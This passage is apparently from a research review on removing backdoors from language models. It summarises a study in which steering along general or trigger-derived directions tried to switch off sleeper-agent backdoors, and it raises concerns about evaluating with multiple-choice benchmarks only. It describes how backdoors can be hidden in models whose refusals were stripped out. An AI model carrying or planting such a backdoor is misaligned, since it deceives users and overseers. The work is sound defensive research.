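Steering takes less work because it doesn't change the weights. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its motivation was the thousands of public models whose uploaders have removed the refusal direction so that the models comply with almost any request. Someone could add a backdoor at the same time, and users would be unlikely to notice.

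The researchers built one direction from six general questions from an Anthropic study of probes for detecting sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but as Harabor and colleagues point out, a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

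The comparison with random directions matters because a strong enough push in any direction can stop a backdoor by damaging the model. The general direction may still help detect whether a backdoor is active, even if pushing along it does not turn the backdoor on or off.

The investigator therefore still needs the trigger for this kind of steering. A working trigger found by a token search, or a text that satisfies a confirmed condition, might be enough to build a useful direction, but the experiment used the known trigger, so it doesn't establish that.

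Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The unlearning results may have the same problem, since Bouger and colleagues checked their models' general abilities with HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, which are all multiple-choice tests. Retraining may not cause the same kind of damage, but a defender would have to read the model's written answers to find out.
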